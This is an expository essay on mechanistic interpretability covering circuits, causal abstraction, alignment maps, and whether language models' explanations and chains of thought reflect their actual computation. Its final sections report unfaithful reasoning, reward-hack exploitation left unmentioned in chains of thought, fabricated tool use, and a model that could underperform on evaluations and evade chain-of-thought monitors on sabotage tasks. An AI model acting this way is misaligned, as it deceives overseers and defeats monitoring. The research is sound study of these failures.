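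These accounts are more alike than they seem. A unit that reads the circle with period 10 and clips low values is active for answers with certain last digits, while one that reads the circle with period 100 is active for a broad range of answers. Someone examining such units one at a time would call them heuristics, but might find a rotation by examining them together. The accounts differ on what the units compute together. If their combined output is an accurate wave in *a* + *b*, the formula should predict the model's answer to any sum within its range, whereas a loose collection of patterns should produce errors where few of them overlap. Neither study tested this directly, and the models they examined are much smaller and older than the leading ones of 2026.

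### Making a procedure easier to state

Researchers have tried to convert networks into programs automatically instead of interpreting each one by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this work to the 1990s, when C. Lee Giles, Christian Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them.

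A recurrent network might read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s is odd, using as its memory a single activation that always settles near 0.1 or near 0.9. The experimenter cuts the range in half, calls the lower part "even" and the upper part "odd", and records how each symbol changes the state. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it alone, and this rule can replace the whole network. With ten units, each cut in two, there are 1,024 possible states, and with a few hundred units there are more than anyone could list, so the method works only if the network visits few of them.

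In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues extended a similar approach with a system that converted the states of small recurrent networks into whole numbers or true-or-false values, searched for formulas connecting them, and printed the result as Python. It recovered working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to program. In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues had instead restricted a transformer from the start so that each of its steps would correspond to a readable line of code. These methods work for small networks on tasks with precise rules.

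Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built the sparse language models in which one circuit closes Python strings. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has few connections and a researcher can trace them. For simple coding tasks, the circuits in sparse models were on average about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

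Another of their circuits determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the detections over the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens, but only 0.05 in 40 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets in long lists, and tests confirmed this. A description of a procedure is better supported when it correctly predicts a failure nobody has yet looked for than when it only matches the model's successes.

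Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so no company would build a leading model this way. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and simplicity, but the researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The method also produces a new, more interpretable network, whose procedures may differ from those of the ordinary model that people use.

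### How hard it is to find a circuit

Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of units that gives the same output as the whole network for a certain input. A layer of 512 units has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible subsets, so trying them all is impossible in practice. In 2024, Federico Adolfi and colleagues gave proofs indicating that many versions of this problem have no method that is both fast and always correct. Finding the smallest set for one input is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems, such as optimal scheduling, for which nobody has found a fast method. Finding a set that works on all inputs is harder still. Many versions stay hard even if the set is small or an approximate answer would do.

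They also found easier problems that are still useful. One asks for a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it cannot do without:

1. Put the units in any order. With all of them present the output is right, and with none of them it is wrong.
2. Delete the first half. If the output is still right, delete half of what remains. If not, restore half of what was deleted.
3. Continue until the search reaches a unit whose deletion changes the output.

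For 512 units this takes about nine runs. The circuit may still include many idle units, so its size is an upper limit on how much of the network is necessary.

Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case. Any fast method would fail on some networks, but trained networks may not be among them. Scheduling is hard in the same sense, yet engineers solve large scheduling problems every day because real timetables have structure that the worst cases lack. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the activations were periodic, guessed the formula and tested it, without searching through subsets of units. Penalising weights during training, or forcing some of them to zero, may also push networks towards the easier cases.

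The proofs imply that a researcher who reports a circuit usually cannot guarantee that no smaller one exists. A circuit is also only a list of parts, so someone still has to work out what the parts do. The results of Adolfi and colleagues do not measure how difficult that is.

### Whether a list of heuristics is a procedure

If a language model adds with several thousand heuristics, a complete list of them might be the best statement of its procedure anyone could give. Whether such a list counts as stating the procedure depends partly on its length. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring an explanation by its length and the length of the corrections needed to recover the network's behaviour from it. They would set a minimum standard of accuracy and then prefer the shortest explanation that meets it.

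For addition modulo 113, the formula is much shorter than a table, since it needs only five frequencies and their weights where the table needs 12,769 answers. For a language model adding numbers below 100, a list of several thousand heuristics, each with its pattern and the answers it favours, is not much shorter than a table of all 10,000 sums. For numbers below 1,000 the table has a million entries, so the same list would be far shorter than the table if it still gave the right answers.

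A shorter description is that the model favours answers in the right range with the right last digit. A person can follow this, and it explains why a wrong answer is likely to be close to the right one or share its last digit, but it does not predict which sums the model gets wrong. That requires the full list of heuristics and how strongly each one favours each answer, because the model combines their effects and one strong heuristic can outweigh two weak ones.

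Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, say a model has principled understanding when it stops relying on a collection of memorised facts and develops a circuit that connects them. Their example of this transition is grokking. Heuristics fall between memorised facts and such a circuit. Each heuristic covers many sums, including some that were not in the training data, but the only connection between heuristics is that training kept them because they helped.

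The full list meets the requirement of prediction, as long as it includes the strengths. It also meets the requirement that a person can follow it one case at a time, since somebody could look up the heuristics that respond to 47 and 38, add their contributions and arrive at 85. That would explain the answer, but they could not explain why the model is usually right about sums without working through them, as they can for the small network using the rotation formula. So the list is a stated procedure for individual answers but a poor account of the model's ability to add. Its main practical value would be in finding the sums for which too few heuristics overlap.

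## When many procedures fit the same network

A procedure can fit a network without being the one the network follows. In the modular-addition experiments, the Clock formula explained 75% of the variation in the scores of a network that behaved like the Pizza procedure. Philosophers had faced a more extreme version of this problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

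### Rocks and traffic lights

An early answer was that an object runs a program if somebody can pair its states with the program's states so that the two change in step. Hilary Putnam suggested something like this in 1967, but by 1988 he was arguing that it made the idea of running a program trivial. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

Suppose a program for a traffic light goes from green to amber to red and back to green, and a rock in the morning sun warms from 10 to 11, 12 and 13 degrees. If we pair 10 and 13 degrees with green, 11 with amber and 12 with red, the rock's temperatures follow the same sequence as the program. If matching the sequence is enough to run the program, then almost any object runs almost any program, and saying that a brain or a network runs a particular one is uninformative.

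David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the pairing has to preserve causal relations. If the traffic light has a button that turns it red, the button and the lamp are separate parts of the program's state. On Chalmers's account, they must correspond to separate parts of the rock, and changing one part must change the other as the button changes the lamp. The rock has no parts related in this way. The pairing covered only what happened to the rock that morning, but a program also determines what would have happened if a pedestrian had pressed the button.

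### Swapping states

In a network, researchers can test what would have happened by changing the activations. Geiger and colleagues build their account of what it is to run a program on causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple procedure and a network respond alike to matching interventions. In symbols, for every intervention *i* that has a counterpart in the procedure,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

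Here *L* is the network and *H* the procedure. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the procedure, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the procedure. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself locate the procedure's variables in the network. To locate them, the researcher also has to assign a separate group of the network's units to each variable.

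Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network for the same-or-different task. In the obvious three-step procedure, let *B*₁ be the decision on whether the first pair matches and *B*₂ the decision on the second, so that the answer is "yes" when *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree. The network starts with the kind of units that detected matching faces earlier, two for each pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \max(0, x_4 - x_3)$$

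The sum *p* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the size of the difference within the first pair, and *q* = *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the same for the second. The next layer and the output are

$$g_1 = \max(0, p - q), \quad g_2 = \max(0, q - p), \quad g_3 = p, \quad g_4 = q$$

$$y = \max(0,\; g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

An output of zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

| Input | *h* | *g* | *y* | Answer |
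|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | max(0, −1.98) = 0 | yes |

Both answers are right, but a network could reach them another way. To test the claim that *h*₃ and *h*₄ together play the role of *B*₂, we take the input (1, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (0, 0, 1, 0) as the source. We run the network on the source and save *h*₃ and *h*₄, which are 1 and 0. Then we run it on the base with these values in place of its own. The first layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), as in the second row of the table, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The same swap in the procedure changes *B*₂ from "match" to "differ". Neither pair now matches, so the procedure also answers "yes".

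This operation is activation patching with a prediction attached, and researchers call it an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the procedure agree after the swap:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, y_{\text{network}}^{\,s_n \to b_n} = y_{\text{procedure}}^{\,s_n \to b_n} \,\big]$$

When each input value is 0 or 1, the network has 16 possible inputs, which give 256 pairs for *B*₂. The network agrees with the procedure on all of them, an accuracy of 100%.

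Trained networks seldom give each variable its own units. Researchers therefore first pass the activations through an alignment map φ, an invertible function that re-describes the same vector in new coordinates. They swap the coordinates assigned to one variable and convert back:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \varphi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

The usual method, distributed alignment search, finds the map by training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the map as a rotation of the activation space, with each variable corresponding to a few of the rotated directions. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's answers after a swap match the procedure's. Geiger's group used this method to find the two intermediate decisions in a trained network after failing to find them in groups of units.

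### When the map does the work

Imagine another network for the same task. It has a unit *d*₁ that is 1 when the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, and a unit *d*₂ that goes straight from all four inputs to the final answer (1 for "yes"). The output copies *d*₂, and nothing reads *d*₁. No unit registers whether the second pair matches. Geiger and colleagues use a circuit like this to show how permissive alignment maps can be. Let the map be

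$$\varphi(d_1, d_2) = (b_1, b_2), \qquad b_1 = d_1, \qquad b_2 = 1 \text{ if } d_1 = d_2, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

This is invertible, and *b*₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. In a base where only the second pair matches, (*d*₁, *d*₂) = (0, 0) and (*b*₁, *b*₂) = (0, 1). In a source where only the first pair matches, both are (1, 0). Replacing the base's *b*₂ with the source's changes (*b*₁, *b*₂) to (0, 0), and converting back gives *d*₂ = 1, or "yes". The three-step procedure gives the same answer for this swap and every other. But the network never compares *b*₁ with *b*₂, because that comparison happens only in the conversion.

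Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that this trick is available almost everywhere. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, every procedure that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps of values that real inputs produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice, and it has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
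2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to fit the procedure's steps into its layers in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map determine which input the network received, and so the value each variable of the procedure should have. The third lets the map produce, after a swap, an activation vector that leads to whatever answer the procedure requires. The map itself then carries out the procedure. The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second. The third can fail in theory, because a narrow final layer may make some words impossible to predict, but this seems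 to be rare.

The theorem guarantees that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them. So the researchers trained maps of increasing power, from rotations to invertible neural networks with several layers. On the same-or-different task, rotations fitted the three-step procedure well in the early layers of a small network and much worse in the third. This difference disappeared with the non-linear maps. Someone who used only rotations would have concluded that the third layer no longer kept the two decisions separate. The most powerful map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which could not do the task. No trained map did better than chance for a procedure that copies the first object and works out everything else in one step, although the theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists.

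For a language task, the researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed procedure is to check whether the giver is the first or second person named, and output the other name. They tested it on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task in training, but non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. A model with random weights has no procedure for working out who received the mango, so the map had learned the task from its own training examples, as a powerful probe can.

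As the models learned, simpler maps became sufficient. The 410-million-weight model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout, including before the first step, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the trained model holds the procedure in a linear form, but write that they cannot justify it formally. In some cases, the linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

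### Several explanations that all pass

Powerful maps are not the only reason many procedures can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

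Researchers usually explain a network in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts. Others start with a candidate procedure and look for places in the network that respond to swapped values as the procedure's variables should. Méloux and colleagues tested both strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. They tested only two candidate procedures, and both had perfect interchange-intervention accuracy in several different places in the network.

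A network wired by hand shows how this can happen. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when a switch is up and 0 when it is down:

$$s = \max(0, a+b), \qquad t = \max(0, a+b-1), \qquad r = a$$

$$u = \max(0, s - 2t + r - 1), \qquad v = \max(0, s - 2t - r), \qquad \text{light} = u + v$$

The light is on when the sum is above 0.5. One procedure for the task is "at least one switch is up, but not both". In the first layer, *s* is above zero when at least one switch is up, and *t* is above zero only when both are. When both switches are up in the base run, replacing *t* with its value from a run with both down gives *s* = 2, *t* = 0 and *r* = 1, so *u* = 2, *v* = 1 and the light comes on. This matches the procedure, in which changing "both" from true to false turns the light on. Every other swap matches it too. A second procedure is "only the first switch is up, or only the second is". In the next layer, *u*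 is above zero in the first case and *v* in the second, and swapping either one always gives the result this procedure predicts.

In this example, a person could reconcile the two procedures by describing both layers in order. The network first checks whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, then works out which switch is up alone. Méloux and colleagues count such explanations as incompatible because they posit different intermediate steps for the same behaviour. Their standard seems right when a researcher offers one explanation as the only procedure, but too strict when each is true of a different stage.

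According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the number of passing explanations grew quickly with the size of these networks, and the same problem occurs in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Holding the task fixed and varying only the input sentences produced circuits with different parts that did the same job and could replace one another. This multiplicity is fairly harmless, since one description of the procedure would cover all the circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is more worrying. It varied the choices an analyst has to make, all of them defensible, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two results may not conflict, because one paper changed the sentences and the other changed the method of analysis, but in the second case a statement of the procedure depends partly on the analyst's choices.

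### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest remedy is to ban the powerful maps. This is reasonable because a network's next layer also starts with weighted sums. The ban also blocks the trick with *d*₁ and *d*₂, because whether two values are equal is not a weighted sum of them. For the same reason, no linear probe could read black and white from an Othello model that encoded "mine" and "yours".

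However, the ban assumes that networks store information in a form that a linear map can find. Small recurrent networks sometimes use onion-like codes that a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has both a non-linear code and a causal role, which supports the assumption for now. But most researchers have searched with linear tools, so the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems.

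Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that matches verbs to subjects normally, and add one unit that registers the subject's gender. The unit has no outgoing weights, so it changes nothing. Suppose its activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and that a second direction, which really does control the verb, is at −0.5 for singular subjects and 0.5 for plural ones. Then "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5). Now let the alignment map pick out the direction halfway between the two:

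$$w = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big((h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) \cdot w\big)\, w$$

With the man as base and the woman as source, the difference is (2, 0), its component along *w* is √2, and the swap adds (1, 1). The result is (0, 0.5), whose second number is positive, so the model writes "are". Swapping in the other direction gives (0, −1.5), and the model writes "is". In these swaps the model appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, although no part of it connects gender with verbs. This happens because the map turns a difference in the first number, which does not affect the verb, into a change in the second, which does.

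The researchers call this a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models on two tasks, verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The false procedure in the gender example is easy to expose because the model still writes "is" in an unedited sentence about a woman. It would be harder to expose if the idle direction tracked something that usually accompanies the right answer, because the unedited runs would then fit the false procedure too. Changing the input instead of the activations is a better check. Replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence leaves the second number at −0.5, so gender does not affect the direction that controls the verb.

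### Preferring the simpler explanation

Another remedy is to penalize complexity. The eight-layer map that fitted a random model had to contain a solution to the task, so the map and the procedure together made a very long explanation. For the trained model, a linear map was nearly enough. Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing the shortest explanation that meets a standard of accuracy. They divide an explanation's length into the length needed to describe the network's parts and wiring and the length needed to relate those parts to concepts that a person has.

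The second quantity depends on the person, as they acknowledge. To compute lengths automatically, they suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Different expectations would give a different ranking. Instead of choosing which maps to allow, researchers now have to choose a code and decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation. Researchers who argued over how powerful a probe should be faced the same trade-off, and Sutter and colleagues note that they never settled it.

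This is still an improvement. Under most reasonable codes, an eight-layer network takes a much longer description than a rotation, so researchers can exclude the worst cases whichever of these codes they choose. Close cases, such as the two descriptions of the staircase light, remain unresolved.

### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. Anyone with a suitable map can control the network through the procedure's variables, and they think this is enough for the network to run the procedure in a minimal sense. But they deny that every procedure a network runs in this sense explains the network's behavior. A good explanation should also predict how the network will behave on inputs not used to find the map, and ideally after further training.

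The evidence suggests that testing a map on new inputs catches many empty alignments. In the experiment about Juana and the mango, Sutter and colleagues also trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. Its accuracy on the new names was low, so it had learned facts about particular names. If the model had represented the order of the names, the map should have worked on both sets.

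Prediction depends less on theory than the other remedies do, but the researcher has to choose the new cases. Geiger's hand-wired network fits its procedure perfectly on inputs of 0 and 1. With graded inputs, it fails when neither pair matches but the difference within one is more than 199 times the difference within the other. For (1, 0, 0.004, 0), the answer should be "yes". But *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.004, so the output is 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004, about 0.002, and the answer is "no". This refutes the procedure only if such inputs count as part of the task. Prediction may also miss some parasites, because an idle direction that separates "man" from "woman" probably separates "king" from "queen" as well.

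### Comparing networks without naming the procedure

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the problem of choosing a procedure by asking only whether two networks share one. They treat two procedures as equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. To estimate this for networks 1 and 2, they proceed as follows:

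1. Alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which gives variants with the same procedure.
2. Check whether network 1's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to network 2's, where "close" means that a linear function can convert one set into the other.
3. Do the same starting from network 2, and repeat with new variants.

If the networks share a procedure, each of the two outcomes of a check should occur about half the time, and the score is near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

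Researchers tested the method, which scores how similar two networks' procedures are, on the task of deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each, so they knew which procedure each network used. Scores were high for networks with the same procedure. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between a sorting network and a counting network, so the score also reflected similarity between different procedures. On the task of naming who received an object, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies in which researchers found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. If the method is reliable, researchers could work out a small model's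 procedure and apply the result to a model many times its size.

Sun and Toneva show that equivalence depends on the class of alignments and the level of detail, so their method still requires a researcher to choose both. With no limits on either, any two networks that do the same task share a procedure, namely "do the task". At the finest level, a network shares its procedure only with exact copies. They also make their variants by altering parts outside a known circuit, and such circuits may not be unique. The method never states a procedure, so it doesn't help someone who wants to follow one.

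Another option is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view on which an explanation needs only to predict the network's behaviour or let people control it. On this view, both descriptions of the staircase light are acceptable. This works if the aim is to give a person a procedure that they can follow and that predicts what the network does, but it is less satisfactory if the aim is to find out what the network's states represent.

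### Consequences for claims about representation

Geiger and colleagues let a state's content depend on its role. The units *h*₃ and *h*₄ represent whether the second pair matches because they do what *B*₂ does in the procedure. If any alignment map is allowed, the other network, which goes straight to the final answer, also has a state that plays this role. By the theorem, so does every network that solves the task and meets the other assumptions. The use condition then excludes almost nothing. The information condition also excludes almost nothing, because under the theorem's second assumption every layer carries all the information about the input. Whether a network represents that two faces match would then depend on which maps the researcher allowed.

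The error condition does no better. The theorem covers procedures that fit a network exactly, on tasks the network gets right, so on any ordinary input the matching state has the value the correct procedure requires. As with the squashed circle, a researcher who calls a state wrong has to prefer a simpler procedure to one that fits perfectly, and the perfect fit always has higher interchange-intervention accuracy. The researcher therefore needs other evidence for the simpler procedure, such as its success on new inputs or the history of training that shaped the state.

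Some of the evidence for representation is less exposed to these problems because nobody trained a map to produce the desired answers. In the Othello model, researchers flipped squares using directions that a probe had learned from the board state, and only afterwards checked how the edits changed the moves. In the gender example, a probe trained to tell "man" from "woman" would rely on the idle unit alone, and editing that unit would not change the verb, so the parasite would not appear.

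The rotation that revealed the two decisions in the same-or-different network is more open to this objection, because training rewarded it for its effect on the answer. In its favour, the linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained for this task scored gradually higher as the network learned. That would be surprising if the maps had been performing the computation themselves.

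## Whether a procedure can be put into words people understand

To test whether a network follows a particular procedure, researchers first need a candidate procedure. They can get one from a language model by asking how it got its answer. The reply is usually fluent and easy to follow, but it describes the model's procedure only if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have been able to check this for a few simple tasks.

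### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, works out sums such as 36 + 59. They trained a replacement network in which 30 million features, nearly all inactive at any moment, replace the model's own units. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influence which others. They treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

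The graph for 36 + 59 contains two paths. One approximates the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other gives the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 that works like an entry in a memorised table and leads to sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The method resembles the overlapping heuristics that other researchers found in Llama.

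The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one example, the model has to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

They then asked the model, in a short conversation, what the sum was and how it had worked it out. It answered 95 and explained that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before. The explanation is right that the last digits were combined separately, but the graph has no step that carries a 1 or adds the tens digits.

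The graph is incomplete, so the model may carry even though the graph shows no such step. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of the computation. But a carry would add little, because the rough path already places the sum in the nineties.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model's explanation doesn't match how it adds because it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to add without them. If so, its explanation is a good prediction of what a person would write. This is plausible but less well supported than the finding that it adds along two paths, because the researchers traced how the model produced the answer, not how it produced the explanation.

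### Reasons that an outsider could guess

People also give sensible explanations of their choices that turn out to be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned its position, and when an experimenter asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

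Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the reasons for their choices from general beliefs about what influences such choices. Part of their evidence was that outsiders who had only a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. A self-report is therefore no evidence that the speaker has special access to the process if an outsider can guess the same explanation. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is no such evidence, because anyone who learned addition at school would have predicted it.

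They accepted that people know a good deal about the contents of their minds, such as what they are attending to, even when they cannot tell how those contents arose. The distinction also matters for language models, because a model would need access to a content to report that it is thinking of lightning, but access to a process to report how it added two numbers.

### Working written out before the answer

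An explanation given before the answer may be more reliable than one given after. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more accurately when they think aloud while solving a problem than when they explain it afterwards. A chain of thought, the working that a language model writes out before its answer, is somewhat similar. The model can also use this working, since each new token depends on the text so far.

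Lindsey and colleagues found one chain of thought that matched the computation and two that didn't. To find the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed that it had computed that root. Asked to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of any calculation. In another version of this problem, the user said they had worked out the answer as 4. The model then gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

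The researchers checked this by changing the number the user suggested. The written working for the cosine changed to fit each suggestion, while the model still found that the square root of 64 is 8.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on a large scale in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

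Chen and colleagues also trained models on six tasks whose scoring had an exploitable flaw. The models learned to exploit it on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

These figures depend a lot on what the test requires. Later in 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps of calculation to use, and the models nearly always wrote the steps out. The two results are compatible because a model can use a one-letter hint without writing anything but has to write out a long calculation. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without planted hints in 2025, asking whether one thing was larger than another and then asking the reverse. Some models answered "yes" both times and gave a different justification for each. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs,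 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%. Claude's low rate doesn't show that its written reasoning is complete, since consistent answers can also have causes the model doesn't mention.

Developers use a second system, called a monitor, to read chains of thought for signs of bad behaviour. Monitorability is how well this works. It differs from faithfulness because the text needs to contain only enough for the monitor to notice a problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what its chain of thought contained and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

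The model's documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so shorter chains of thought probably don't account for the drop. OpenAI found no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it stresses that Astra violated fewer restrictions than Sol overall. It also stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The tests therefore show mainly what Astra can leave out, not how often it does so in normal use.

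Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more of its work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could read none of a model's reasoning steps.

### Concepts placed inside a model

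A chain of thought may leave out what influenced the model, but perhaps the model could report its internal states if asked directly. An experimenter can test this by changing a state while keeping the text the same, so that someone reading only the text couldn't detect the change. If the model's report changes to match the new state, the report must depend on that state and not only on general knowledge about what models tend to do.

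Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025):

1. He recorded the model's activations for a prompt about one word, such as "lightning", and subtracted the average for many other words. The remainder is a vector for that concept.
2. He told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one.
3. In some trials he added the concept's vector during the run, and in others he added nothing.

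At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%, and a model that was guessing would rarely name the right concept.

In the successful trials, the model reported the injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, which suggests it wasn't inferring that something was wrong from odd sentences in its own writing. Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. The test used questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether people can breathe underwater, and the injections did not make the model say "yes".

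The results support limited access to contents. The model missed most of the injections even under the best conditions, and success depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of his paper, Patrick Butlin finds prima facie but not conclusive evidence that language models represent their own representations, which could explain how they describe their own processing.

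Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the stockings study. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When he injected the vector for bread into the activations from before that word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. So its answer depended on whether a matching state had come earlier, which is a sensible way to tell one's own words from somebody else's. But any reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

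### States that a model can put into words

These experiments show that some states reach a model's reports, but not which ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the last layer, for the same token and later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

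$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the vector at layer ℓ for token *t*. Combining this average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Activity along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to write "soccer" at some point, though not necessarily as the next word.

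The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens detected "soccer" just before the model named it. The researchers then swapped the amounts of activity along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions and left the rest unchanged. In a vector of three numbers, where the first measures soccer and the second rugby, this would change (3, 0.5, 2) to (0.5, 3, 2). After the swap, the model reported that it had thought of rugby.

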